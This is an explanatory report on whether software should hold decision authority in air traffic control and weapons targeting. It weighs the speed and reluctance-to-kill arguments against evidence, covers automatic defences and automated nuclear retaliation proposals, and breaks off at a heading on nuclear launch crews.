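# Giving AI authority over air traffic control and weapons: the operational arguments and the steps to approval

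## What it means to give a machine authority over aircraft or weapons

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and in order as they move through shared airspace. Targeting is how armed forces find something to attack, decide whether to attack it and use a weapon against it. Software does much of the work in both, such as tracking aircraft, predicting which flight paths will cross, picking out vehicles in drone footage and steering missiles. People still make most, but not all, of the decisions on which lives depend, and for decades some engineers, officers and officials have argued that software should make more of them. Their two main operational arguments are that people are too slow and, in the case of weapons, that people hold back from killing. Opponents dispute the evidence for both, and add that a machine may fail in a situation nobody tested, with no one in a position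 to step in.

Authority is the power to have a decision carried out without anyone else's approval. An advisory system recommends an action, which a person must then accept. This distinction does not depend on how good the software is. A program that works out a perfect route for every aircraft over southern England has no authority if a controller must accept each instruction. The pressure plate in a landmine does have authority, because it sets off the charge without anyone's approval.

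### A flight, from the plan to the last resort

Air traffic decisions about an airliner begin hours before it leaves the gate, with flow management, which plans routes and departure times so that no part of the airspace receives more aircraft than it can handle. If thunderstorms are going to halve an airport's capacity, flow managers hold flights on the ground so that they do not queue in the air. Computers forecast demand, and the AI planning tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* recommends routes and times, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A mistake at this stage mostly causes delays, because other people can still correct it once the aircraft is flying.

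An aircraft in flight passes through a series of sectors, blocks of airspace that each have a controller in charge. Pilots must follow that controller's instructions on heading and height. The controller's first duty is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a set distance apart. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the basic course at NATS, the main British air traffic control company, sets that distance at 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. Trainees also learn to aim for more than the minimum, by leaving traffic in a state that would remain safe even if they gave no further instructions.

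Suppose a pilot wants to climb through the level of another aircraft that is crossing their path. The controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the crossing aircraft, or turn the crossing aircraft behind the climbing one and let the climb continue. Both options are safe, but they differ in which aircraft loses time and fuel and in how they affect the next aircraft along, so even a routine conflict requires planning as well as geometry. According to Carvell and colleagues, the tools in use flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest how to resolve the conflicts, and no system in operation makes the controller's decisions. The closest they found was ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol that had not entered service.

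Before an aircraft reaches the edge of a sector, its controller must agree with the next one where it will cross and at what level. *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification*, in the FAA's handbook for American controllers, describes the handoff that follows as the transfer of the aircraft's radar identity from one controller to another. The handbook's *5-4-3. METHODS* lists the permitted ways of doing this, including pointing at the aircraft on a colleague's display, calling on a landline and using the computer system. Responsibility for separation passes at a separate point, usually where the flight path crosses the boundary, according to *Transfer of Control* (2025) in SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety. A computer can thus already pass on an aircraft's details while two people make the decision. A machine in charge of a single sector would also have to keep agreements with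 the human controllers of all the neighbouring sectors.

If all of this fails, airliners also carry an airborne collision avoidance system, usually TCAS II, which works from radio signals between aircraft and does not depend on the controller. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016), a first alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and warns the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre. A "resolution advisory" follows at 15 to 35 seconds and prescribes a vertical manoeuvre. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends. SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* puts the vertical gap they aim for at 300 to 700 feet, less than a controller would keep, because the purpose by then is only to avoid a collision.

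The software chooses the manoeuvre, and although its instruction is called an "advisory", the pilot has almost no discretion in flying it. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires crews to respond immediately and manoeuvre as indicated, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. International rules give the advisory priority over a conflicting instruction from a controller. In a study for Eurocontrol, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) checked radar recordings from the core of European airspace and found that pilots often did not fly the advisories correctly, and that aircraft flew every day with the device out of service or set to give warnings only. A machine can therefore have less authority in practice than the rules give it when a person has to carry out its decisions.

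### A target, from detection to damage assessment

Armed forces call the corresponding sequence the kill chain, and doctrines divide it up in slightly different ways. Suppose a reconnaissance drone is flying over a front line. Detection occurs when its camera registers something warm under the trees. Identification means establishing what the object is (a tank, a tractor, an ambulance) and whose it is. A commander then decides whether to attack, weighing what the attack would achieve against the danger to civilians nearby and checking it against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may use weapons. The commander also chooses a weapon. Engagement is the use of that weapon against that target. In the last step, damage assessment, someone checks what the strike hit and whether to strike again. A wrong assessment can lead directly to another attack.

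Even a small strike divides these steps among several people. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission with drones that pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. Each drone has its own pilot, another operator watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander decides whether to engage. Hitting one target with one drone takes three to six people.

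A military can use software at one of these steps and not the others. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects for a review published in October. The projects' uses of AI include identifying targets automatically and processing surveillance, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, software mattered most near the end of the chain. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that operators selected the final targets on their screens, but a drone that lost its radio link could adjust its own path and detonate on impact.

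Software that only recommends targets can still influence who is killed. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a provision in the House version of the 2026 defence bill that would require Pentagon guidelines for AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including through target development and engagement recommendations. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, argued that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control, because the software that recommends targets also shortens the time for stepping in. Their argument concerns how well people use their authority and does not show that they have lost it, since a commander who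 approves a hundred recommendations without reading them is still the person who approved them.

### The ladder of control

Several arrangements lie between a person doing everything and a machine doing everything. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Rung | How it works | If the person does nothing | Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
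| Manual | A person decides and acts | Nothing happens | 1 |
| Advisory | Software offers options or recommends one; a person carries it out | Nothing happens | 2–4 |
| Action on approval | Software carries out its choice once a person approves | Nothing happens | 5 |
| Action unless vetoed | Software announces its choice and acts unless a person stops it | The action goes ahead | 6 |
| Action without a veto | Software acts, and may or may not inform anyone afterwards | The action goes ahead | 7–10 |

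The scale in the last column comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who set out ten levels of automation in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their top four levels differ mainly in what the computer tells the person afterwards, which matters a great deal to an investigator but much less to the question of who decides. The European ATM Master Plan, the programme for modernising the continent's air traffic management, uses a different scale. It runs from level 0, low automation, to level 5, full automation, with decision support at level 1 and conditional automation at level 3. Level 1 corresponds roughly to the advisory rung of the ladder and level 5 to the top. The levels in between do not match the rungs neatly, because the European scale also grades how many tasks the machine performs and under what conditions. Two systems at the same level can therefore leave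 a controller with different powers.

Authority passes from the person to the machine between the third rung and the fourth. Through the third rung, a person must approve each action and is "in the loop". On the fourth, the machine can start an action without approval, but the person can stop it once it is under way and is "on the loop". On the top rung, the person can neither approve nor stop an action and is "out of the loop". Sheridan and Verplank's level 7 can belong with the fourth rung in practice if the computer reports an action early enough for someone to reverse it.

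How much control a veto gives a person depends on how much time they have to use it. A controller who disagrees with an automatic instruction to turn can usually cancel it with a second instruction before the aircraft has gone far. Someone supervising a missile a few seconds from impact may have no real chance to press the abort button. Two systems at the same level of automation can therefore leave people with very different amounts of control, and a proposal to keep a human "on the loop" should state how many seconds that human will have to intervene.

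### When a weapon counts as autonomous

The most influential definitions for weapons come from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. In June 2026 the White House ordered a further update. Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 directive, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, used "human operator". Dropping "human" changes little, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

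A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Software can find and track possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not, so an officer who orders a weapon to destroy any tank of a given model has left the selection of targets to the machine.

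In one subtype, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, a person can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security describes this as having a human "on the loop", and semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop". In American usage, a supervised weapon is still an autonomous one, which people often miss in public arguments about "fully autonomous weapons".

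The same missile, with the same hardware and code, can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it. Some homing missiles look for their target only after launch, when a seeker in the nose switches on. The Department of Defense classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. If a crew sees four enemy tanks on an open road with nothing else nearby, selects the group and fires, the missile is semi-autonomous, even though the crew didn't select which of the four the seeker would lock on to. If the crew instead fires into a valley where they expect tanks but have seen none, the seeker locks on to whatever matches, and the missile works as an autonomous weapon because nobody has selected a target.

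The classification of real systems also depends on procedure. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and according to Just Security, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call on each potential target, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous as used. Even with full access to the drone's software, an inspector would need to read the orders of the unit flying it to determine its category.

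The definitions leave some cases open. Just Security poses one in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the commander's selection of the group still allows the drones to hunt down the tanks one at a time, or whether it lapsed when the group broke up.

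CSIS objects more broadly that people still read the definition as if autonomy were a feature of the munition. Software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to hundreds of drones may be what selects the targets, and Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover such software explicitly. The current text already partly does this. If a weapon is semi-autonomous only when an operator selects the target, and an operator is a person, then a drone sent against a target that software alone chose is not semi-autonomous. A person clicking through a list that software drew up is a harder case, because the definition counts that as selection however little thought went into it.

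### Who decides in December 2026

"Handing over control" is therefore many decisions. Each sets the level of automation for one function, such as resolving conflicts in a sector or choosing targets for an attack. That level applies only within operating limits, which are the places, times, targets or traffic for which someone has approved the system to act. An air traffic agency could automate handoffs at night and leave everything else as it is. A navy could let software fire at incoming missiles but not at boats.

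The entries below rest on public sources, mainly American and European. The entry on choosing targets for attack is the least certain. Just Security knew of no report that US forces had fielded an offensive weapon that picks its own targets, and of no official statement ruling it out. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban such weapons but requires senior approval for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (the most capable general-purpose kind) inside an autonomous weapon. Accounts of Russia's V2U drone conflict. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly select and engage targets with no operator. CSIS says in one passage that no country has fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia has come closest, and in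 another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

| Function | Who holds authority | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Planning routes and departure times | Flow managers and airlines, with software forecasts and recommendations | Advisory |
| Keeping aircraft apart within a sector | The sector controller; software flags possible conflicts | Manual, with alerts |
| Handing an aircraft to the next sector | The two controllers; software can transmit the handoff | Manual or action on approval |
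| Avoiding an imminent collision | Onboard software chooses the manoeuvre; the pilot must fly it unless it would endanger the aircraft | Advisory in form, close to authority in effect |
| Identifying and proposing targets | Analysts and commanders, increasingly from software recommendations | Advisory |
| Choosing a target for an attack | A commander or operator in publicly known US practice; accounts of Russia's V2U conflict | Manual to action on approval; possibly higher for the V2U |
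| Steering a munition to a target that a person chose | Onboard software, in homing weapons | Often action without a veto after launch |
| Shooting down missiles or drones that attack a ship or base | Software under an operator's supervision, where the crew has activated an automatic mode | Action unless vetoed |

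## Checking the claim that people are too slow

The argument from speed depends on two claims. The first is that some situations leave less time than a person needs to detect what is happening, understand it, decide and act. The second is that doing nothing in that time would cause more harm than a machine's mistakes would. Where both are true, a person can only authorise the action in advance, by switching a system on and setting its operating limits. Arithmetic is enough to check the first claim, but checking the second requires evidence about the machine.

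The arithmetic is simple:

time available = (distance ÷ closing speed) − time the response takes

Closing speed is the rate at which the gap shrinks. The response is everything that must happen after the decision, such as an interceptor's flight or an aircraft's turn. Distance is measured from the point where a sensor first detects the threat, so moving the sensor can change how much time people have to decide.

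### Missiles, airliners and sectors

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, where the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away, the lower end of the range of distances in Military Wiki's *Sea skimming*. The missile covers that distance in 93 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

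The crew gets only part of that time. *Missile Defense Problem*, a textbook chapter by Boord and Hoffman, works through an example in which the defensive system needs 10 seconds to react once its radar has found the target. Suppose the crew also wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second and so needs 5 seconds to get there. The slower missile reaches that point 77 seconds after it appears, which leaves the crew 62 seconds. The faster one gets there in 26 seconds, which leaves 11. A practised crew could approve a launch in a minute. In 11 seconds someone could press a button, but could hardly check that the object on the radar is a missile.

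Crews can also have time to respond but use it up working out what is happening, as the crew of the American frigate *Stark* did in May 1987. An Iraqi jet fired an Exocet missile at the ship from 22.5 nautical miles away, about two minutes' flight. According to a timeline by Station HYPO, a naval history site, a lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. With a minute left, the officer directing the ship's weapons put its automatic gun, Phalanx, on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to that officer, and the missile hit seconds later.

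Two airliners flying head-on, each at 480 knots, close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. If they are 5 nautical miles apart, the minimum horizontal separation, they will meet in about 19 seconds. A controller who notices only then must choose a manoeuvre, radio it to a crew and wait for them to fly it. Onboard collision avoidance skips most of those steps, and its earliest resolution advisory, 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet, would come when they were about 9 nautical miles apart.

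The same figures show why a pilot still has time to fly the manoeuvre the software chooses. The software's calculations allow the pilot 5 seconds to start responding, followed by a climb or descent at 1,500 feet a minute. Even with only 19 seconds to go, that leaves 14 seconds, in which each aircraft moves about 350 feet vertically. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass roughly 700 feet apart, or a little less because neither reaches its full rate immediately. So the speed argument supports letting software choose the manoeuvre and requiring pilots to follow it, but it does not show that software must also fly the aircraft.

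A sector controller works on a much longer timescale. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in a May 2026 speech that controllers' software checks for conflicts 18 minutes ahead, according to AIN's *FAA Eyeing AI, Machine Learning To Optimize Airspace, Scheduling*. Two airliners flying head-on would be 288 nautical miles apart at that point. Even if the instruction and the turn took two minutes, the controller would have 16 minutes left.

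Bedford considers 18 minutes too short because a controller who moves an aircraft out of one conflict cannot tell whether its new path will cause another in the next sector, not because controllers react slowly. Bedford wants computers to remove conflicts among some 55,000 flight paths before the aircraft take off, and said that AI's role was "not to replace people". Workload also limits controllers. Bedford gave 19 aircraft as the most that a sector should hold at once, and 18 minutes divided evenly among 19 aircraft is 57 seconds each. Smaller sectors, more controllers or better-spaced departures could also relieve this shortage of attention. Anyone proposing to automate a sector because controllers are "too slow" should specify whether they lack attention for each aircraft or information about conflicts in the next sector.

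| Function | Time before it is too late | What the speed argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| Planning routes and departure times | Hours | Advice only |
| Resolving a conflict within a sector | Up to about 18 minutes | Advice only |
| Avoiding an imminent collision | 15–35 seconds | Software chooses the manoeuvre |
| Shooting down a sea-skimming missile | About 30–90 seconds | Software fires within limits that people set; the case is weaker for slow missiles |
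| Stopping a rocket fired at a tank | Often under a second | Software fires without waiting |
| Attacking a bridge or a depot | Hours or days | Advice only |
| Attacking a vehicle that is about to disappear | Seconds to minutes | Faster approval; machine authority only if losing the target is worse than hitting the wrong one |

### How automatic defences work

Navies and air forces accepted the speed argument long ago. American engineers built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. By 2017 at least 89 countries had such systems. People often still made the decision to fire. In the late 1950s the American SAGE network combined radar reports and showed its operators which defences could reach an intruder. The operators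 then gave the order, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank. Later versions could send updates straight to the shooters.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, shows how far the delegation now goes. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The evaluation is crude. According to SIPRI, the system checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship and whether its speed lies between two limits, which the crew can adjust. Guns of this type seldom carry equipment for telling friend from foe. Phalanx reaches only about 1.5 kilometres, a distance that the slower missile in the example above would cover in 5 seconds and the faster one in under 2.

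The crew makes its decisions beforehand. A commander decides when to activate the system, and air defence crews generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Most larger systems can run with an operator either in or on the loop. The crews of Patriot and Iron Dome, which protect wider areas, choose the mode to suit the threat. Aegis, the system that coordinates the weapons of many American warships, can attack as well as defend, but SIPRI reports that its fully automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

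These limits work because few harmless things fly straight at a warship at close to the speed of sound. Designers have allowed fewer kinds of target in more crowded surroundings. The ship-based Phalanx can fire at fast boats as well as missiles, but its land-based version, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting something else.

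Tank defences have the least time to react. They detect an incoming rocket or missile and usually fire a small charge at it. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one fired from 10 metres. All 17 models in the survey select and engage projectiles without human approval, though a crew inside the vehicle can shut the system down. Nobody disputed that people were too slow, but the United States had still not fielded such a system by 2017, partly because the explosion could hurt civilians or friendly soldiers nearby.

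Keeping a person in charge does not remove that kind of danger. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By SIPRI's account, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but officers under stress believed that a fighter was diving at them. The crew of the *Stark* had made the opposite mistake a year earlier, when they were too slow to recognise an attack. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, at least once after the software misidentified the target and an operator accepted the identification. Time pressure makes both human and software errors more likely, and handing the decision to software removes only the human errors.

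Mass drone attacks extend the case for automatic fire, more because of the number of drones than their speed. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 kilometres, which is ample time for one decision. If forty arrive together and each decision takes 15 seconds, one operator can deal with only thirteen. Four operators could handle all forty, but not eighty. A commander could instead approve a rule, such as firing for the next five minutes at anything in a certain area that is heading for the base. Phalanx works this way, but its speed test is much less useful against these drones, because light aircraft and helicopters also fly at around 50 metres per second. Near an airport, such a rule would also need reliable data on every civilian flight.

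Some of the slowness in drone defence comes from equipment approval rather than from operators, and automatic firing would not reduce it. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memorandum of September 28, 2026, told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. Hegseth also wants tested systems to get their authority to operate in days or weeks instead of months.

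### When the radio link fails

When a drone's radio link is jammed, the operator cannot act, however much time is left. This is a large problem in Ukraine, where pilots launch an estimated 200,000 remote-controlled drones a month and both armies jam radio signals. The link often fails late in the flight, as the drone nears the enemy's jammers or drops too low for a clear line of sight to its pilot.

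One remedy leaves the choice of target with a person. The pilot marks the target on the video feed while the link still works, and software on the drone steers it towards that image for the remaining distance. Operators also chose the targets in Operation Spiderweb, where the drones could finish an attack alone after losing contact. If the image matching works, the drone attacks the target that the pilot approved.

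Some drones, possibly including Russia's V2U, go further and find their own targets. Jamming alone does not justify that step, because a drone that loses contact before anyone has chosen a target could turn back, come down harmlessly or fly to coordinates set before launch. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Independent targeting adds the chance to hit things that nobody had yet found. That may be very valuable to an army, but it needs its own justification, with evidence on how often the software picks the wrong target.

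Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail. It objects that current AI is most fragile in those same conditions, when no human can stop it. Deveraux (2026), a US Army War College monograph more open to such weapons, examines three missions for them: striking critical targets, protecting forces and denying terrain to an enemy. Reaction time is a strong reason for autonomy mainly in the protection mission. A weapon that waits in a valley to keep an enemy out may have hours to respond, and the argument for making it autonomous rests on lost communications or a shortage of soldiers.

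The jamming argument also gives little support to the central targeting software that CSIS describes, because a jammer that cuts off the pilot will usually cut off that software too. The argument supports only what the drone can do with its own sensors. Even that is in tension with official policy, because CSIS reads the White House memorandum NSPM-11 as requiring that people be able to monitor and correct what an AI system does, and nobody can do either for a drone that is out of contact.

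### Matching a faster enemy

Another argument is that an enemy whose machines act in seconds may win while one's own forces wait for approval. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, called the speed and accuracy that AI could bring to command "very compelling", especially in space and cyberspace (quoted in Scharre, 2018). But he thought it unreasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life.

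The argument is strong for a duel between a missile and a ship but weaker for a campaign. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to go from spotting a target to hitting it, and the commander's approval takes 30 seconds of that. Removing the approval would save 2.5 percent of the time. Better sensors, quicker data links or a launcher closer to the front would probably save more and keep the commander's approval. An armed force that wants to match an opponent's speed should therefore measure each step of its kill chain before deciding which to automate.

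Each side may prefer to be faster whatever the other does, but if both speed up equally, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to correct a mistake. Neither side can avoid this alone. For example, two fleets of armed drones might patrol a disputed coast, each programmed to return fire at once. If one fleet's software misidentifies a flare as a missile, that fleet fires. The other fleet fires back, and the first fleet's software registers this as confirmation of an attack. At two seconds a turn, there could be thirty turns of firing in a minute, before either commander has reached the other by phone.

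CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) bases its version of this worry on the theory of "normal accidents". The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that failures are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads to the next with little time to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a chain of faults and automatic responses unfolded within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one vital valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They had the authority to intervene throughout, but did not understand what the plant was doing.

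CNAS adds that people make different mistakes, whereas copies of the same software can all make the same one. A fleet of identical weapons could all misread a signal in the same way at the same moment. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do that, although one soldier who misreads a signal may still cause a disaster.

Scharre also points to the stock market plunge of May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour while trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but no similar authority can halt fighting between two armies. These comparisons show that fast automated systems can run out of control. How often armed systems would do so is unknown, because rival fleets with this much autonomy have not yet fought each other.

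The Phalanx defence system has been at sea since 1980 without setting off such a spiral, which is some reassurance. This is probably because it destroys what is coming at the ship and doesn't fire at the launcher, so a false alarm usually gives the other side nothing to respond to. That safeguard would be easy to lose. SIPRI notes that Israel's Trophy tank defence can already calculate where a shot came from. Connecting that calculation to a gun that fires back automatically would create one of the two automatic systems needed for such a spiral.

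### Gaining time instead

One way to leave the decision with people is to detect the missile earlier, when it is farther away. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship has a horizon of about 235 kilometres for the same sea-skimming missile, instead of 28. By the same formula, the fast missile then takes 4 minutes 20 seconds to arrive, and the slow one 13 minutes. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the radar also has to pick out a small object among the reflections from the waves, and a submarine could still fire from close by.

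Hardening can reduce the need to decide within seconds, because a tank with thicker armour or aircraft in concrete shelters can survive a hit. Doctrine can help too. A navy can keep its ships farther from a hostile coast, and an air force can spread its aircraft over more bases. These measures all cost money or limit freedom of action, and none will save a tank from a rocket fired at 50 metres. But anyone whose proposal treats the seconds available as fixed should have to say whether measures like these could give people more time.

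### Automating the nuclear response

The most extreme use of the speed argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that warning times are shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, while land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might allow six minutes. They argue that deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that retaliation will follow, so a president who has no time to order it invites attack. They suggest that the president choose responses in advance and that an AI system detect the attack, pick the matching response and order it.

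Lowther and McGiffin weigh three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence shows an attack is coming. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its adversaries, so that those countries feel the same pressure and agree to arms control. The two writers see serious drawbacks in each. They admit that AI has failed in many ways and do not insist on automation. They mainly want planners to face the loss of time.

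Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describe a more detailed design. In manual mode, the system would analyse warning data and show the president the option closest to the one chosen in peacetime. In automatic mode, which a president could switch on in a crisis after telling the adversary, it would order the response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each stage, and any disagreement would bring in a person. Lowther and McGiffin also point out that, with or without automation, presidents would have less than ten minutes to decide and do not take part in the exercises that might prepare them.

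The precedent is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union deployed in the 1980s and Russia is believed to keep in service. As Lowther and McGiffin describe it, the leaders activate the system, which then checks that it can still reach them. If contact is lost, Perimeter treats the leaders as killed by an American strike and launches missiles that broadcast launch codes to the remaining nuclear forces. Former Soviet officers have said that a crew in a deep bunker would still have had to take the final step, so the system may never have been fully automatic.

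Perimeter would act after an attack had cut off the leadership, while the proposed American system would act on a warning of attack. Perimeter therefore gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait out a doubtful warning instead of firing at once. The difference matters because the six-minute deadline is partly a choice of doctrine. It binds a president only if the response must leave before the enemy's warheads land. Retaliation can wait for hours if enough submarines and mobile missiles would survive, along with someone authorized to order it.

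Firing early lets Phalanx save a ship by destroying the incoming missile, but an early retaliatory strike does not stop warheads already on their way. It might destroy weapons the enemy has held back, but its main value is in deterring the enemy from attacking in the first place. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting many American deaths. Automatic retaliation would not prevent those deaths either, unless the threat of it had deterred the attack.

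False alarms are another risk. If two algorithms each wrongly reported an attack once in a thousand tests, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in the same test once in a million. But algorithms that learn from the same data or read the same satellites can make the same mistakes, and then the second check adds little. CNAS gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a single tsunami knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators in 2011. The United States currently confirms a launch with both infrared satellites and radar, which gives better protection because the two methods work differently. An automated system could keep both checks, but it would remove the person who can doubt a warning that both sensors support.

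The proposal quickly drew opposition. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described it as giving AI control over the launch button, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The manual mode would be compatible with that agreement and could give a president most of the time saved in analysing the warning.

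## Checking the claim that people hold back from killing

An automatic nuclear response would save time, but it would also remove the officers who turn the launch keys and might refuse to. The argument that people hold back from killing usually combines three claims: that machines will fire when people will not, that machines spare soldiers psychological harm, and that machines would kill fewer people wrongly because they feel no fear or desire for revenge. The first and third claims imply opposite advantages, since a machine would kill more people than soldiers who rarely shoot, but fewer than soldiers who shoot too readily when frightened or angry.

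### Whether soldiers fire

The best-known evidence that soldiers hold back is a figure in *Men Against Fire*, a 1947 book by S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War. Marshall wrote that on average no more than 15 percent of the men in an American infantry company fired at the enemy during an engagement, and that even in the most spirited companies only 25 percent did. According to American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot*, Marshall blamed fear, lack of initiative and an upbringing that teaches people to dread aggression. The figures supposedly came from group interviews with about 400 companies soon after combat. For the Korean War, Marshall reported that 55 percent fired.

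Dave Grossman's *On Killing* brought the figure to a wider audience. Grossman, a psychologist and former US Army officer, argues that most people have a strong inborn resistance to killing and that armies have learned to train it away. By his account, 15 to 20 percent of American infantrymen were willing to fire in the Second World War, about 50 percent in Korea and more than 90 percent in Vietnam.

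Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, searched for Marshall's data in the 1980s and found none. Marshall said he spent two to four days questioning a company about one day of combat. At that rate, 400 companies would have taken him until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after the war ended. The assistant who travelled across Europe with Marshall did not remember him asking who had failed to fire, and the surviving notebooks contain no calculations. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". The battle that Marshall studied most closely, on Makin Island in the Pacific, is also evidence against his claim that men held back from firing. The Army's history of it, which Marshall drafted, describes "trigger-happy" men shooting at bushes and trees.

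*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) added the testimony of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan recalled that Marshall questioned about half a dozen men at a time for an hour or two, took few notes and brought up firing only in passing. Chambers considers the one-quarter figure "probably a guess".

Even accurate figures would not have shown that soldiers resist killing. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) points out that Marshall had no time for follow-up interviews, so he could not tell whether the same men held their fire in every battle. A rifleman may also hold his fire because he has no target, is exhausted, or has orders not to give away the unit's position. Harold Leinbaugh, who commanded an American rifle company in 1944 and 1945, calculated that a standard attack by a division of 13,000 sends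 only about 1,500 men forward, leaving the rest with nothing to fire at.

Engen compared Marshall's claim with Canadian records from the same war. Canadian soldiers were urged in training to wait until a shot would count, and when officers mentioned the volume of rifle fire in their battle questionnaires, they usually complained of too much. British and Canadian weapons specialists interviewed soldiers from more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe and reported no widespread failure to fire. Some US Army reports did contain complaints of it, so certain American units may have had a problem, but nobody knows how large it was.

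Grossman's own figures weaken the case for machines. If training had raised the share of infantrymen who fired to more than 90 percent by the time of Vietnam, a machine that always fired could add little. More fire is also not always better. In 1971 an American lieutenant on patrol with South Vietnamese troops walked into an ambush. The experienced soldiers took cover to work out where the enemy was, but the lieutenant jumped up and emptied a magazine, because his instructors had taught him that only a quarter of troops fire and that he had to set an example.

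### Nuclear launch crews

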